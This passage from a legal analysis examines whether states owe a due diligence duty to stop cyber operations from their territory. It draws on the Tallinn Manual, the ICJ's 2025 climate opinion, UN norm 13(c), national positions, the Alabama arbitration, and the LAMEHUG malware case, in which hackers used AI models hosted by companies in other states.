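Rule 7 requires a state to take all feasible measures to end an operation that meets the tests in Rule 6. The Tallinn experts applied this to operations that were under way or, at most, imminent, and rejected a general duty to prevent future ones. A state would therefore not have to monitor its networks. The experts reasoned that attacks are too frequent and too fast for states to prevent them all, and that monitoring threatens privacy. *Due diligence*, published by CCDCOE, a NATO-accredited cyber defence research centre in Tallinn, also adopts a definition without a duty of prevention.

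Suppose a government learns in January that a group on its territory plans to attack foreign hospitals in June. The Tallinn experts think it would not have to act yet. Coco and de Souza Dias disagree, because they think the amount and certainty of the state's information matter more than how soon the attack will come. Their view seems the better reading of the Corfu Channel duty. Albania breached that duty by failing to warn ships before they reached the mines, and it would be odd if a state with months to prepare were allowed to wait until the last moment.

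The practical objections are also weaker against a limited duty of prevention than against a duty of constant surveillance. Coco and de Souza Dias reply that due diligence never requires the impossible and that a state must respect human rights in carrying it out. A government can follow up a specific warning without reading everyone's traffic.

They go further and argue that a state with technology that could anticipate attacks must use it as far as possible, within the limits of human rights law. That would put the heaviest duties on the states that monitor their networks most, and would give other states a reason not to acquire the technology. The requirement to have a basic apparatus only partly removes this incentive, because a state could meet it without advanced monitoring.

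**The patchwork argument.** Coco and de Souza Dias do not rely on Corfu Channel alone. They argue that four sets of existing duties together require states to prevent, stop and redress harm through computers, whether or not states ever agree on a special rule of "cyber due diligence":

- the Corfu Channel duty;
- the no-harm duty;
- the duty under human rights law to protect people within a state's jurisdiction, including from private companies and criminals;
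- duties under the law of armed conflict, such as precautions to protect civilians from the effects of attacks.

These duties existed before the internet, and Coco and de Souza Dias argue that general rules of international law apply to new technology unless states make an exception. Their argument is persuasive only in showing that the lack of a special rule does not by itself free states from older ones.

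Human rights law is of limited help to a state whose ministry is hacked from abroad, because it protects individuals within a state's jurisdiction, and lawyers disagree about when that includes people in another country. The law of armed conflict adds little in peacetime. That leaves the Corfu Channel and no-harm duties, each with its own conditions. A victim state cannot combine the most convenient elements of each, such as the lower threshold of the no-harm duty and the immediate breach of the Corfu Channel duty, into a single rule.

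### What the Court added in 2025

The climate opinion is the Court's fullest account of due diligence so far, and it was unanimous. Advisory opinions do not bind states, but lawyers and courts give the Court's reasoning a lot of weight. Three parts of the opinion could matter for hacking.

The Court called the standard for protecting the climate "stringent" and required heightened vigilance because it found that the risk was urgent, scientifically beyond dispute, and a threat to every state. More generally, it held that a state must do more as harm becomes more probable and more serious.

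Some governments had argued that they were not responsible for emissions by private companies. The Court answered that due diligence requires states to regulate those companies, and that a state that fails to do so is responsible for its own failure. States must also enforce and monitor the rules effectively.

The third part requires a state to act on less information. The Court endorsed a 2011 opinion on seabed mining, in which the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea held that a state fails in due diligence if it disregards "plausible indications of potential risks". That is a lower threshold than the serious risk of genocide that Serbia should have recognised. States must also actively seek, as far as they are able, the scientific information they need to assess a risk, and should not delay action just because the science is uncertain.

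The Court also held that the standards for measuring a state's diligence may come from non-binding norms as well as binding ones, a point that has had less attention. If the same is true for hacking, a voluntary norm agreed at the UN could help define reasonable conduct without becoming an obligation itself.

### Does the climate opinion carry over to hacking?

Eric Talbot Jensen, a law professor at Brigham Young University, expects some governments and scholars to apply the ICJ's climate change opinion to hacking. He warns against this in the Lieber Institute's *The ICJ Advisory Opinion on Climate Change and Cyber Operations* (2026), arguing that due diligence has developed separately in each field and is much more demanding in environmental law. The Tallinn experts described a minimal duty for cyber operations, with no obligation to monitor, a high threshold of harm and a strict requirement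 of knowledge. A duty of heightened vigilance would reverse much of that. States would have to monitor their networks, and because private companies run most of the internet, governments would intrude far more into private systems.

Jensen is right about heightened vigilance. The Court tied it to the particular character of climate change, for which it had decades of scientific assessments that governments accept. No comparable agreement exists about the risk from hackers in any one country. The precautionary approach is also hard to transfer. Almost every large network shows plausible indications of some future misuse, so a state that had to act on all of them would in effect have the general monitoring duty that the Tallinn experts rejected.

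Some of his other objections are less convincing. He worries that states with little technical capacity could not meet the standard, but the Court made the standard depend on capacity and accepted that a state without the means to obtain or use the relevant information may not be at fault. He also notes that duties to notify and consult would probably rule out operations such as Stuxnet, the malware that damaged Iran's nuclear equipment. But that limit on states' own operations does not justify letting them ignore what hackers do from their territory.

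The best argument against Jensen is that much of the opinion did not come from environmental law. The Court took the distinction between conduct and result from a genocide case and the duty about territory from a case about naval mines. For the duty to regulate private actors, it cited Pulp Mills and its 1980 judgment on the seizure of the American embassy in Tehran. Anyone who rejects the climate opinion as a precedent for hacking still has to address those cases. Other fields are already borrowing from the opinion. McGill University's *With Due Diligence*, for example, discusses what it means for activities in outer space.

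A duty of prevention also doesn't have to lead to mass monitoring. In the national positions that CCDCOE has collected, Austria and Costa Rica both accept that states must take reasonable measures to prevent violations, but deny that a state must monitor everything. Austria expects a state to have a minimum of technical infrastructure and capacity, and Costa Rica expects reasonable vigilance over networks. Two governments cannot settle the law for other states, but their positions show that a workable standard exists between the Tallinn experts' minimum and the standard Jensen fears.

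The parts of the opinion that restate general law therefore apply reasonably well to cyberspace. A state cannot excuse its inaction on the ground that the hackers or the companies they used were private, and it must enforce its laws as well as pass them. The stricter parts, including heightened vigilance and the duty to act on plausible indications of risk, would need support from state practice in cyberspace before anyone could treat them as binding there.

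### A checklist for a case

The victim state has to establish each of the following points. The last column gives the disagreements that could change the result.

| Element | What the victim must show | What lawyers dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Territory or control | The attackers used computers in the state's territory, or infrastructure that its government controls | Whether it is enough that traffic passed through the country |
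| Violation of a right | The operation was contrary to a right of the victim state; under the no-harm duty, harm across a border is enough | Whether remote spying violates any right, and whether the no-harm duty covers non-physical harm |
| Seriousness | The consequences were more than minor | Whether they must be "serious" or only "significant", and whether the Corfu Channel duty has a threshold at all |
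| Knowledge | The state knew of the operation, or should have known, in time to act | Whether knowledge of a future risk is enough, or only of an attack that is under way or imminent |
| Capacity | The state had, or should have had, the legal and technical means to do something | How much basic apparatus every state must have |
| Insufficient effort | The state did less than was reasonable with those means | Whether it had to take preventive measures or only to warn the victim and help end the attack |
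| Resulting harm | The harmful act took place | Whether a failure to guard against the risk can be a breach by itself |

Austria's position illustrates the duty with a hypothetical case. A criminal group in state A encrypts the files of state B's foreign ministry and demands a ransom. B traces the activity to A but cannot show that A's government is behind it. B notifies A, which rejects the allegation and refuses to investigate. Austria concludes that A has violated its duty. On these facts, that conclusion is hard to dispute, because A knew of the group and made no effort to act.

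If A had investigated promptly but failed to find the group, it would probably have met the standard, even though B's files stayed locked. If the group had secretly copied the files instead of locking them, B would first have to show that the copying violated one of its rights.

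## Does the duty bind states in cyberspace?

Governments disagree on whether due diligence binds them in cyberspace. All United Nations members have accepted a voluntary norm against knowingly letting anyone use their territory for unlawful cyber operations. Germany, France, Japan and many other states also regard this as a legal duty. The United States, the United Kingdom and Israel have argued that there is too little state practice to support such a rule.

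The answer would determine the legal outcome in Austria's example from the previous section, in which state A refuses to investigate a gang that encrypted the files of state B's foreign ministry. If the duty is binding, A has broken the law and owes B reparation. If it is only a norm, B can protest or expel A's diplomats, but it has no legal claim based on A's inaction.

### From court judgment to voluntary norm

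For most of the past two decades, small Groups of Governmental Experts negotiated the UN's texts on cyber operations. The UN convened six of these groups from 2004, according to EU Cyber Direct's *The permanent turn of the UN Global Mechanism on ICT Security*. They worked by consensus, so a single government could keep a sentence out of a report.

*International law* (Gronke and Steinbrecher, 2026), a chapter in a UN research institute's history of the talks, traces how due diligence became part of them. In 2013 a group of experts accepted for the first time that international law applies to states' use of information and communications technologies (ICTs). The group also set out some expectations about due diligence. Later groups discussed international law and voluntary norms under separate headings, so each idea had to go under one or the other.

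The 2015 report of the UN Group of Governmental Experts includes due diligence among its 11 voluntary norms. Under norm 13(c), states "should not knowingly allow" others to use their territory to commit internationally wrongful acts by means of information and communications technologies (ICTs). The General Assembly then called on all states to be guided by the report.

The norm closely resembles the Corfu Channel principle, which the International Court of Justice described as an obligation in 1949. The experts instead used the word "should" and labelled the whole list of norms voluntary and non-binding. Some governments infer from this that states did not believe they had such a duty in cyberspace. The experts may also have been restating an existing duty in the only form they could all agree to.

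### What the 2021 report added

The next group failed to reach consensus in 2017. Its successor, with experts from 25 states, adopted a report on 28 May 2021 that explains how states should apply each norm. The group included experts from China, Russia and the United States, as well as from European states that consider the duty binding, so the explanation has support from every side of the dispute.

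Under norm 13(c) of the United Nations' *Report of the Group of Governmental Experts on Advancing Responsible State Behaviour* (2021), a state that is aware of a wrongful operation, or is notified of one in good faith by another state, should take whatever steps are appropriate, reasonably available and feasible to detect, investigate and address it. The norm covers operations that start in the state's territory or pass through it. The experts did not expect states to monitor everything on their networks. A state without the means to act can ask other states or private companies for help, and a state that helps must not use the opportunity to hack anyone.

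The report also sets out a procedure in which the victim notifies the state from which the activity comes. That state acknowledges the notice and makes every reasonable effort to help establish whether a wrongful act has occurred. Acknowledging the notice does not mean accepting the allegations, and the notice alone does not make the state responsible for the attack. Ukraine, for example, could have notified the United States that the LAMEHUG malware was using an American company's service, and American officials could have contacted the company without admitting fault.

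This version of the duty is narrower than the one Coco and de Souza Dias find in general international law. It depends on what a state knows or has been told, not on what it should have known, and it concerns activity already under way. But it also covers states that the traffic only passes through, which is broader than some lawyers would accept.

Strictly, only a state can commit an "internationally wrongful act", so the phrase is as awkward to apply to private hackers as the wording of the Corfu Channel judgment. The 2021 experts tried to address this by writing that a state should not let "another State or non-State actor" commit wrongful acts from its territory, but they did not explain how a private group could commit one. State-sponsored intrusions fit the wording better, but a victim that has to show a state was involved loses much of the advantage of relying on due diligence.

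In the most serious cases, a victim state can rely on norm 13(h) without showing that the activity against it was an internationally wrongful act. The norm asks states to respond to appropriate requests to mitigate "malicious" activity that comes from their territory and targets another state's critical infrastructure. The experts gave health care, energy, financial services and elections as examples of critical infrastructure, and left each state to decide what else to include. A state whose hospital was under attack would do better to rely on norm 13(h) than on norm 13(c), although both are voluntary.

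### The Working Group could not agree

From 2021 to 2025 the talks continued in an Open-ended Working Group, which every UN member could join. Gronke and Steinbrecher report that France, Thailand, Denmark, Japan and Czechia described due diligence as an obligation. Thailand and Egypt tied it to each state's capabilities. The United Kingdom wanted to discuss it alongside the voluntary norms. This choice mattered because a government that discusses due diligence as international law partly concedes that it is law.

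States did not reach consensus on whether the duty binds them or on exactly what it requires, though many took part in the discussion of international law. Gronke and Steinbrecher counted 44 participating states at the first session and 73 at the last.

The Working Group adopted its final report, the United Nations' *UN OEWG 2021-2025 Final Report* (2025), on 11 July 2025. The members dealt with their disagreement by mentioning due diligence in two places. In the section on norms, they repeated norm 13(c) and welcomed further discussion of it. In the section on international law, they only listed due diligence among the topics on which states had expressed views "without prejudice to their positions".

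Two other passages help those who think the duty is binding. States agreed that voluntary norms do not replace or alter their legal obligations, so norm 13(c) cannot cancel a duty they already had. They also agreed that the principles that flow from sovereignty apply to their jurisdiction over ICT infrastructure on their territory. Supporters regard due diligence as one of those principles, but the report does not list it, and a sceptical government could accept both passages without changing its position.

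The members also noted that large language models had "reduced barriers to entry" for malicious activity, including through AI-generated malware, but did not connect this to norm 13(c).

### The first plenary of the Global Mechanism

The General Assembly has since endorsed a permanent forum, the Global Mechanism, to replace these temporary groups. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists the Mechanism's first substantive plenary for 20–24 July 2026 and the first meetings of its two thematic groups for 7–11 December. One will discuss specific security problems across all parts of the UN framework, including international law, and the other will work on helping states build capacity.

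The July debate on international law is the most recent evidence of governments' views, although the chair had asked delegations to shorten their speeches. The United Nations' *Substantive Plenary Session of the new Global Mechanism* (2026) is an automatic transcript, not an official record. Switzerland spoke for 33 states from several regions, including Brazil, Canada, Egypt, Germany and Ghana. It proposed five areas of international law for structured discussion, including "state responsibility and due diligence".

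The European Union named due diligence among the "fundamental principles and rules" of international law that states must respect in cyberspace. Estonia called it an obligation, and Costa Rica listed it as existing law. South Africa repeated the wording of norm 13(c) but went further, concluding that a state notified of harmful activity "must" take reasonable steps. It added that its national position was still developing.

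Vanuatu spoke more cautiously of the due diligence "expectations" that come with sovereignty over infrastructure. It said that for small states, clarity about these expectations determines whether accountability for malicious activity is realistic or only theoretical. Colombia wanted guidelines on what states should do about malicious actors on their territory, and technical cooperation to help less capable states detect them. It thought the obligation should apply equally to all states, whatever their level of technological development. That is hard to reconcile with Thailand's and Egypt's view, unless Colombia meant that the same duty requires less of states with fewer means.

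Speakers raised AI mostly in a separate debate on threats. Romania warned that AI models were amplifying familiar attacks such as phishing and ransomware, and the African Union asked the first thematic group to prioritize AI. Interpol said AI was "supercharging" the criminal supply chain, according to the United Nations transcript of that debate. Interpol also mentioned its work against "bulletproof" hosting, in which businesses rent out servers and ignore complaints about their customers.

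Pakistan came closest to addressing the problem of AI hosts when it complained that states had repurposed commercial cloud infrastructure and software for military and intelligence operations, which made oversight exceptionally difficult. None of these speakers connected AI to due diligence or discussed a state's duties when a company on its territory runs a model for foreign hackers. Applying norm 13(c) to such a case therefore extends a general norm to a situation that governments have barely discussed.

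### Where governments stand

National positions are the best evidence of what governments believe the law is. The United Nations' *Official compendium of voluntary national contributions* (2021) contains 15 of them, and many other states have published theirs separately. Some governments use ambiguous wording and others want a new treaty, so the positions do not divide neatly into two groups.

| State or organisation | Is the duty binding now? | Recent developments |
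|---|---|---|
| Germany, Netherlands | Yes | Joined the statement by 33 states in July 2026 |
| France | Yes | Asked in July 2026 for a common understanding of the concept |
| Japan | Yes | Asked in July 2026 for more work on state responsibility |
| Costa Rica | Yes | Repeated its view in July 2026 |
| Estonia | Yes | Reviewing its national position for the third time |
| Thailand | Yes, according to each state's capabilities | Published its first national position in 2025 |
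| African Union | Yes, in its 2024 common position | Writing guidelines on how to apply the UN norms |
| European Union | Yes, in its 2024 common understanding | Repeated its view in July 2026 |
| Australia | Ambiguous: a state that is aware and able "should" act | Joined a statement in July 2026 that did not mention due diligence |
| United Kingdom | No, it is a voluntary norm | Did not mention due diligence in its July 2026 speech |
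| United States | No, state practice does not support it | 2021 position |
| Israel | No, state practice does not support it | Warned in July 2026 against transferring rules from other fields |
| New Zealand | Not settled | Opposed new binding rules for now in July 2026 |
| Canada | Not settled | Joined the statement by 33 states in July 2026 |
| Russia | Wants a treaty to make the voluntary norms binding | Repeated its proposal in July 2026 |
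| China | Supports negotiating a treaty | Did not mention due diligence in its July 2026 speech |

Australia's contribution to the compendium leaves unclear whether it considers the duty legally binding. Australia derived the responsibility from sovereignty and discussed it under the law of state responsibility, which suggests a legal duty. But it wrote that a state which knows of a wrongful act and is able to end it "should take reasonable steps", and "should" is the language of a non-binding norm. Australia may have wanted to encourage other states to act without committing itself to a rule that they could enforce against it.

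Canada, one of the states that doubt the duty is binding, signed the Swiss statement. In doing so it accepted that due diligence belongs in a discussion of international law, which the United Kingdom had resisted in the Working Group. But the statement also described important questions about how the law applies as still open, so Canada did not concede that the duty is binding.

Other states are still forming or revising their views. Italy plans to update its 2021 position. Mauritius has drafted its first position, which includes due diligence among five main principles, and was waiting for approval to publish it.

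The EU told the July plenary that more than 100 states have published positions on international law in cyberspace, individually or collectively. Most of them are covered by two documents, the common positions of the African Union, which has 55 members, and the EU, which has 27. If all of these governments hold the view in their common position, the states that consider the duty binding far outnumber those that deny it. But the African Group told the plenary that each state still decides its own legal position, so the African Union's document should not be counted as 55 separate statements of belief.

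Russia argued in July that the voluntary norms are insufficient and that only a treaty can make all states comply with them. It also said that the technical and legal peculiarities of the digital world prevent existing international law from applying automatically and in full. China called Russia's draft convention a very good basis for discussion. Such a treaty might make norm 13(c) binding, but until then Russia can treat the norm as a political commitment.

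Cuba argued more directly that no primary rules govern the due diligence of states, or of the private interests that control much of cyberspace. In its view, voluntary norms let states escape responsibility when they fail to act. Cuba thus shares the European supporters' view that inaction should have legal consequences, but not their view that it already does.

### Why many governments consider it law

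The main argument for the duty is based on sovereignty. A state has the exclusive right to police its own territory, so a foreign victim cannot lawfully send officers there to seize a server. If the state had no duty to act, nobody could lawfully stop an attack that its government chose to ignore. Australia said that a state "necessarily shoulders" this responsibility along with its rights over its territory.

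Due diligence also offers a remedy when attribution fails. Japan argued in its 2021 position that a victim unable to attribute an operation to any state may still hold the territorial state responsible for its own failure to act. This matters more as attackers become harder to trace. The operator who sent requests to Claude, Qwen and DeepSeek through private relays made it hard even for the AI companies to identify their customer. A victim in such a case might be able to show which country's servers the attacker used without being able to identify the attacker.

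Supporters of the duty can also cite Coco and de Souza Dias, who argue that general rules cover new technology unless states make an exception. UN members have repeatedly agreed that international law applies in cyberspace, so on this reasoning a government that denies the duty would have to prove that states had made one.

### Why others disagree

In positions published in 2020 and 2021, the United Kingdom, the United States, Israel and New Zealand did not find enough state practice, or enough acceptance of it as law, to establish a customary rule of due diligence in cyberspace. The United Kingdom added that states had described the expectation of due diligence as a non-binding norm.

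The voluntary label on norm 13(c) does not show whether the norm reflects an existing legal obligation, because the same list includes at least one norm that does. Under norm 13(f), states "should not" damage critical infrastructure through activity "contrary to [their] obligations under international law". That conduct is unlawful by definition, yet the experts still used "should".

The argument about practice is stronger. National computer emergency teams help each other every day, but they may do so out of courtesy or self-interest, and such cooperation does not create a legal rule. States also rarely accuse each other of breaching due diligence. At the July plenary, Ukraine claimed that Russian authorities in occupied Ukrainian territory maintained a "permissive environment" for cybercriminals. This claim is very close to a due diligence complaint, but Ukraine did not accuse Russia of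 breaching that duty. If the victims of tolerated hacking do not invoke the rule, it is harder to prove that states regard it as law.

The lack of accusations does not prove the opposite either. A government may keep quiet to protect its intelligence sources or avoid a dispute. Brazil warned the plenary that a state's failure to protest against conduct or a position does not mean it agrees, and this applies to both sides of the argument.

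Israel told the plenary that states should not presume that rules from physical domains apply in the same way to cyberspace. Data can move instantly through several countries, largely on privately owned infrastructure. This is a good reason to be careful about what counts as using a state's territory, since a request to an AI model might pass through one country and be answered in another. It is a much weaker reason to excuse a state that knows a company in its capital is serving a foreign attacker and can easily order the company to stop.

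Some governments fear that a binding duty would push them to monitor all traffic. The 2021 experts said the norm does not require this, and the Austrian and Costa Rican positions show that a binding duty need not require it either. The objection is serious only against a broad duty of prevention, which few governments have accepted.

**The burden on poorer states.** Kiribati sent three people to the plenary, who together handled the country's cybersecurity policy, incident response and legal work. A government of that size could not investigate many complaints about foreign hackers. The duty requires only what is within a state's capacity, according to both the 2021 explanation and Thailand's view. Even so, a small state might have to use scarce time proving to a larger one that it had done what it could.

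Poorer states are also potential victims, and Kiribati described international law as its only defence. It asked for patience about new binding obligations until states like itself have the capacity to apply existing law. This request supports technical help and modest expectations, but does not imply that a government may ignore an attack it could easily stop.

If the duty is binding, a victim state may be able to take countermeasures against a territorial state that breaches it. Countermeasures are otherwise unlawful acts meant to make a wrongdoer comply, and a breach of a voluntary norm gives other states no legal right to take them. A government could become a target because of an attack that it neither ordered nor wanted. This would particularly concern countries with large hosting industries, such as the United States, which could receive many complaints and would sometimes fail to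 deal with them in time. No government in the July debate gave this as its reason for rejecting the duty, but it would be a rational one.

On balance, the case for a minimal binding duty is stronger than the case against it. There is little reason for a general rule about territory to stop applying because the harmful act took place on a computer. But the version with the most support only requires a state that knows of a specific operation to take the reasonable steps within its power. States that reject a legal duty have mostly accepted the same conduct as a non-binding norm. A duty to search for hackers or to act against general risks has far less support. Even the narrow duty may not help a victim that complains to the United States or the United Kingdom, since either could reply that it has never accepted the rule.

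### The International Law Commission's project

The UN's International Law Commission is now studying due diligence across international law. Penelope Ridings, the member who leads the project, delivered a first report in March 2026, and the Commission debated it in July. The project is at an early stage and is not specifically about cyberspace, so it has not settled the dispute.

The Commission cannot make law by itself, and its members serve as independent experts rather than government representatives. But its texts can become influential without a treaty, as its 2001 articles on transboundary harm did. Several participants in the cyber talks want to draw on its expertise. Italy, for example, suggested at the July plenary that Commission members brief the Global Mechanism.

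For cyberspace, much will depend on whether the Commission treats due diligence as an independent obligation or as a standard of care that applies only where another rule creates a duty. If it is independent, a victim of hacking could rely on it directly. If it is only a standard, the victim would first have to establish another rule, such as the Corfu Channel principle, and show that it covers the operation. The United Kingdom and the United States could then accept everything the Commission writes about reasonable effort and still deny that they owe it in cyberspace.

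Governments comment on the Commission's work each autumn in the General Assembly's legal committee, the Sixth Committee. These comments could become evidence of what states accept as law, including states that have never published a position on cyber operations. A comment on due diligence in general would be weaker evidence than one that mentions cyberspace, because a government may accept the duty for rivers and pollution but not for computer networks.

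## Which state must act, and what follows if it does not?

In the LAMEHUG case, Russia is responsible for the intrusion if APT28 carried it out and it broke international law. Of the other states involved, the United States had the clearest reason to act, because American companies answered the malware's requests. If due diligence is binding, which the United States has denied, the American duty began around 17 July 2025 and required little more than contacting those companies promptly. China, where Alibaba trained and published the model, probably had no duty to act.

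### Where the companies and servers were

Hugging Face is a Delaware corporation, according to its *Terms of Service* (2022). It will probably remain American-owned, since the chipmaker Nvidia expects to complete its purchase of the company in the first half of 2027, as reported in Tech.eu's *Nvidia confirms $12.93BN purchase of Hugging Face* (2026).

But Hugging Face probably did not run the model itself. Simonovich found that the malware used a Hugging Face address that forwards text requests to another company, Hyperbolic. The version disguised as an image generator used a third company, Nebius, to make its pictures. Hugging Face's *Inference Providers* lists both companies as partners that run models for its users. Hyperbolic is headquartered in San Francisco and Nebius in Amsterdam.

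Hugging Face explains that users of this forwarding need no account with the partner, because the charges go to their Hugging Face accounts. Hyperbolic may therefore have seen only requests from Hugging Face and been unable to tell the hackers from anyone else.

The location of the machines is less certain. Hyperbolic sells computing power from many suppliers, so a Californian company may have answered from hardware in another country. An undated list of Hugging Face's suppliers, copied by ToS;DR, a site that collects terms of service, includes Amazon in the United States, OVH in France, and Google in both the United States and a region that covers Europe, the Middle East and Africa. The list does not show which supplier handled the forwarding in July 2025.

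Rule 6 of the Tallinn Manual depends mainly on territory. If the model ran on a rented machine in Finland, for example, the hackers used Finnish territory to run it, and the American link would depend on the requests that passed through Hugging Face. The no-harm duty uses a broader test of jurisdiction or control, which would probably cover the United States in either case because American authorities can give orders to both companies.

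According to SSSCIP, the attackers put their control servers on legitimate systems they had broken into, and Simonovich traced the emails to a commercial service that hides its customers' addresses. The attack also ran through the states where those machines were located, although the owners of the hacked systems were victims themselves.

### What each state would have had to know

| State | Part in the operation | When it knew or should have known | What it could have done |
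|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | Suspected sponsor | From the start, if its military intelligence ran the operation | End the operation |
| China | Alibaba trained and published the model | No sign that it knew before 17 July 2025 | Almost nothing, because the weights were already public |
| United States | Hugging Face forwarded the prompts and Hyperbolic's service answered them | About 17 July, or earlier if Ukraine told it directly | Have the companies revoke tokens, preserve records and help warn victims |
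| Netherlands | Nebius's service produced the decoy images | About 23 July, when Simonovich named the company | Contact Nebius, with little effect on the theft of documents |
| States with hacked or rented servers | Attackers sent emails, controlled the malware and received stolen files | When somebody gave them the server's address | Have the server cleaned or disconnected, and preserve its contents |

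Google saw the malware in June, but a private company's knowledge does not count as its government's. It is also unclear whether Ukraine contacted American officials after CERT-UA received the first report on 10 July. The notice of 17 July named the service and the model. Six days later, Simonovich published the wording of the prompts, the forwarding addresses and the approximate number of tokens, which was enough for a host to search for the traffic. After that, an American cybersecurity agency could hardly claim it had no reason to know.

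The means to act were also available. Hugging Face could have suspended the accounts without a court order, because its terms allow it to suspend any user at any time, with or without cause. But officials would have had to request the debugging logs quickly, because Hugging Face keeps them for at most 30 days. Even a prompt request might have produced little about the accounts, since the logs don't include tokens.

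The hardest element for Ukraine to establish would be the violation of a right. LAMEHUG copied documents, and lawyers disagree about whether remote copying infringes sovereignty. The African Union's 2024 common position treats any unauthorised access by a state to computers on another state's territory as unlawful, which would settle the point in Ukraine's favour. The United Kingdom does not accept that sovereignty is a separate rule that such access can break. If the malware had erased the ministry's files, far fewer governments would dispute that it violated Ukraine's rights.

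The war does not create a duty that fills this gap. Chatham House, a research institute in London, points out that all states must exercise due diligence to ensure respect for the law of armed conflict. That law prohibits attacks on hospitals, for example, but not spying on an enemy's ministries.

The states that hosted the hacked servers would have had a simpler duty once they knew about the hacking. *The Attribution of Cyber Operations to States in International Law* (Chen, Coco and colleagues, 2025), a joint study by Chinese and European lawyers, reports the European members' view that a state must at least stop a continuing wrongful operation that starts in or passes through its infrastructure. A server that receives stolen files is easier to deal with than ordinary transit traffic, because police can find it and switch it off. But before anyone told them, these states had no particular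 reason to suspect one hacked machine among thousands.

### Does publishing a model mean that territory is "used"?

Running a model during an intrusion fits the Corfu Channel judgment's wording about the use of territory fairly well. LAMEHUG could not collect anything until a server returned a command, so the machines that ran Qwen contributed to the intrusion as it happened. A hacker's control server does little more than send instructions, yet few lawyers would say that its location is irrelevant. This comparison weakens the objection that the server running Qwen only returned text and that the harm happened on a computer in Ukraine.

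Publishing the model is much further removed from the intrusion. Alibaba released this model in November 2024 for programmers in general, about eight months before the attack became known. The hackers may never have contacted a computer in China. In Corfu Channel, the Court considered whose waters the mines lay in and who knew they were there. The mines were of a German type, but the Court did not treat their place of manufacture as a reason to hold anyone responsible.

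The knowledge requirement leads to the same answer. China would have needed some reason to know of a particular operation, or at least of a serious and specific risk. Common knowledge that hackers value good programming tools is not enough. By the time the facts became public, it was too late to recall the copies of the model.

The no-harm duty offers a better argument against the developer state, because it covers risky activities within a state's jurisdiction, whether or not anyone "uses" the territory. On this view, releasing a model is itself a hazardous activity, much like running a smelter. But the International Law Commission's 2001 articles cover only physical harm, and a released model, unlike a smelter's fumes, does nothing to a foreign ministry until someone decides to attack it. The attacker's decision would matter less if the model were so dangerous that misuse was practically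 certain and the developer state knew this before the release, but nobody has shown that this was true of Qwen2.5-Coder.

Repositories are a harder case because a download does use a server in the host state. But the download ends before the intrusion begins, and the repository plays no part in the intrusion itself. If the host state were warned that a particular group was about to download a particular file, it might be able to act, but blocking one site would rarely stop a group that could get the file elsewhere.

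A developer's state can have a duty to act when the developer runs the model itself. In the Zhuhai case, a victim with the logs could have asked the Chinese authorities to have the operator's DeepSeek account closed. China's duty would have arisen because DeepSeek was running the model, whether or not it had also published the weights.

### The *Alabama* and the telegraph

International law has dealt before with private companies that supply tools for wars between others. In 1862 a shipyard at Birkenhead, near Liverpool, built a ship for agents of the Confederacy, the southern states fighting the United States government. From June the American minister in London sent the British government evidence of the ship's purpose. Officials were slow to decide, and the ship sailed unarmed on 29 July. Other vessels brought its guns to the Azores, and as the *Alabama* it captured or destroyed more than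 60 American merchant ships.

Britain agreed in an 1871 treaty to arbitrate the American claims. One of the treaty's rules required a neutral state to use due diligence to prevent anyone from equipping a ship in its jurisdiction if it had reasonable ground to believe that the ship would make war on a friendly state. In 1872 the tribunal in Geneva awarded the United States $15.5 million in gold for the *Alabama* and other cruisers. The arbitrators held that a neutral must take care in proportion to the risk that its failure creates for the warring states. They also rejected Britain's defense that its own law had given officials too little power.

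The award is weaker authority than its fame suggests, because Britain agreed to have the case decided under the treaty's rules while denying that they had been law in 1862. States later included a similar duty in the thirteenth Hague Convention of 1907, on neutrality at sea, but they replaced "due diligence" with a requirement that a neutral government use "the means at its disposal".

The closest modern parallel is a host that continues to serve a known hacking group after its government has received a detailed warning. As in 1862, the government would have evidence, a company within reach and a limited time to act. If it had never given any authority the power to order a host to act, its excuse would be the one that failed for Britain. A developer that trained a model to a hacking group's order would resemble the shipyard even more closely than the host does. Alibaba's position was quite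 different because it published a general tool for everyone and had no known dealings with the hackers.

Other rules from 1907 favour the developer state. Under Article 7 of the fifth Hague Convention, on neutrality in land war, a neutral state need not stop private exports of arms, or of anything else useful to an army or fleet. If a neutral state could let its companies sell rifles to one side, it is hard to see why it would have to stop them from publishing a programming model. But many states have since accepted treaty limits on arms exports. Article 7 also covers only what neutrality requires, so it doesn't cancel a state's duties under other rules.

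Under Article 8 of the same convention, a neutral state need not stop the warring states from using telegraph or telephone lines, including private ones. Hugging Face's forwarding service resembles a telegraph line. Hyperbolic's service resembles one only partly, because a telegraph company passed on messages its customers had written, while the model produced new commands, which the malware then ran. The comparison is more convincing for the period before a warning, when neither a telegraph company nor an AI host could reasonably check every message for a hidden military purpose.

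Under Article 9, a neutral that does restrict such exports or communications must treat both sides equally. An American order to cut off Russian military hackers but not Ukrainian ones would be hard to reconcile with that rule.

**When neutrality law applies.** Neutrality law applies only during an armed conflict between states, and only to states that are not parties to it. Russia and Ukraine are in such a conflict, so it could in principle cover LAMEHUG. But the United States has supplied Ukraine with weapons, which a strictly neutral government may not do. Some lawyers think a state may help the victim of aggression without joining the war, but if the United States relied on this view, it could not easily claim the traditional exemptions. For intrusions in peacetime, such as those against Thai and Taiwanese systems, the Hague rules and the *Alabama* award are analogies at most.

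### Aid or assistance to another state

A state can also be responsible for helping another state break international law. This rule, which the International Court of Justice has treated as customary law, is in Article 16 of the International Law Commission's 2001 articles on state responsibility. The helping state must know the circumstances of the wrongful act, and the act must be one that would be unlawful if the helping state committed it. The Commission added in its commentary that the aid must be given with a view to facilitating the act and must contribute significantly to it. Lawyers disagree about whether this means the helper must share the other state's purpose or only know of it.

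The Court said in the Bosnian Genocide judgment that complicity requires a positive act of help, whereas a state can breach a due diligence duty to prevent by doing nothing. American officials who failed to call Hugging Face would not be aiding Russia in this sense.

China does not meet the test either. Alibaba's release is not an act of the Chinese state merely because the company is Chinese, and releasing the model to the whole world eight months earlier does not show that China knew of a Russian plan. If a Chinese ministry had let APT28 run the model on the ministry's machines, knowing what they would be used for, China would have taken part in the hacking, and Ukraine would not need to rely on due diligence.

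Article 16 covers only help to another *state*. Chen and colleagues conclude that funding, tools, shelter and tolerance are all insufficient to attribute a private gang's acts to a government. A government that gives a gang hacking tools may still break a different rule. In 1986 the International Court of Justice held that the United States had violated international law by arming and training the Nicaraguan *contras*, although the Court did not attribute the *contras*' conduct to the United States.

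### When the territorial state is the suspect

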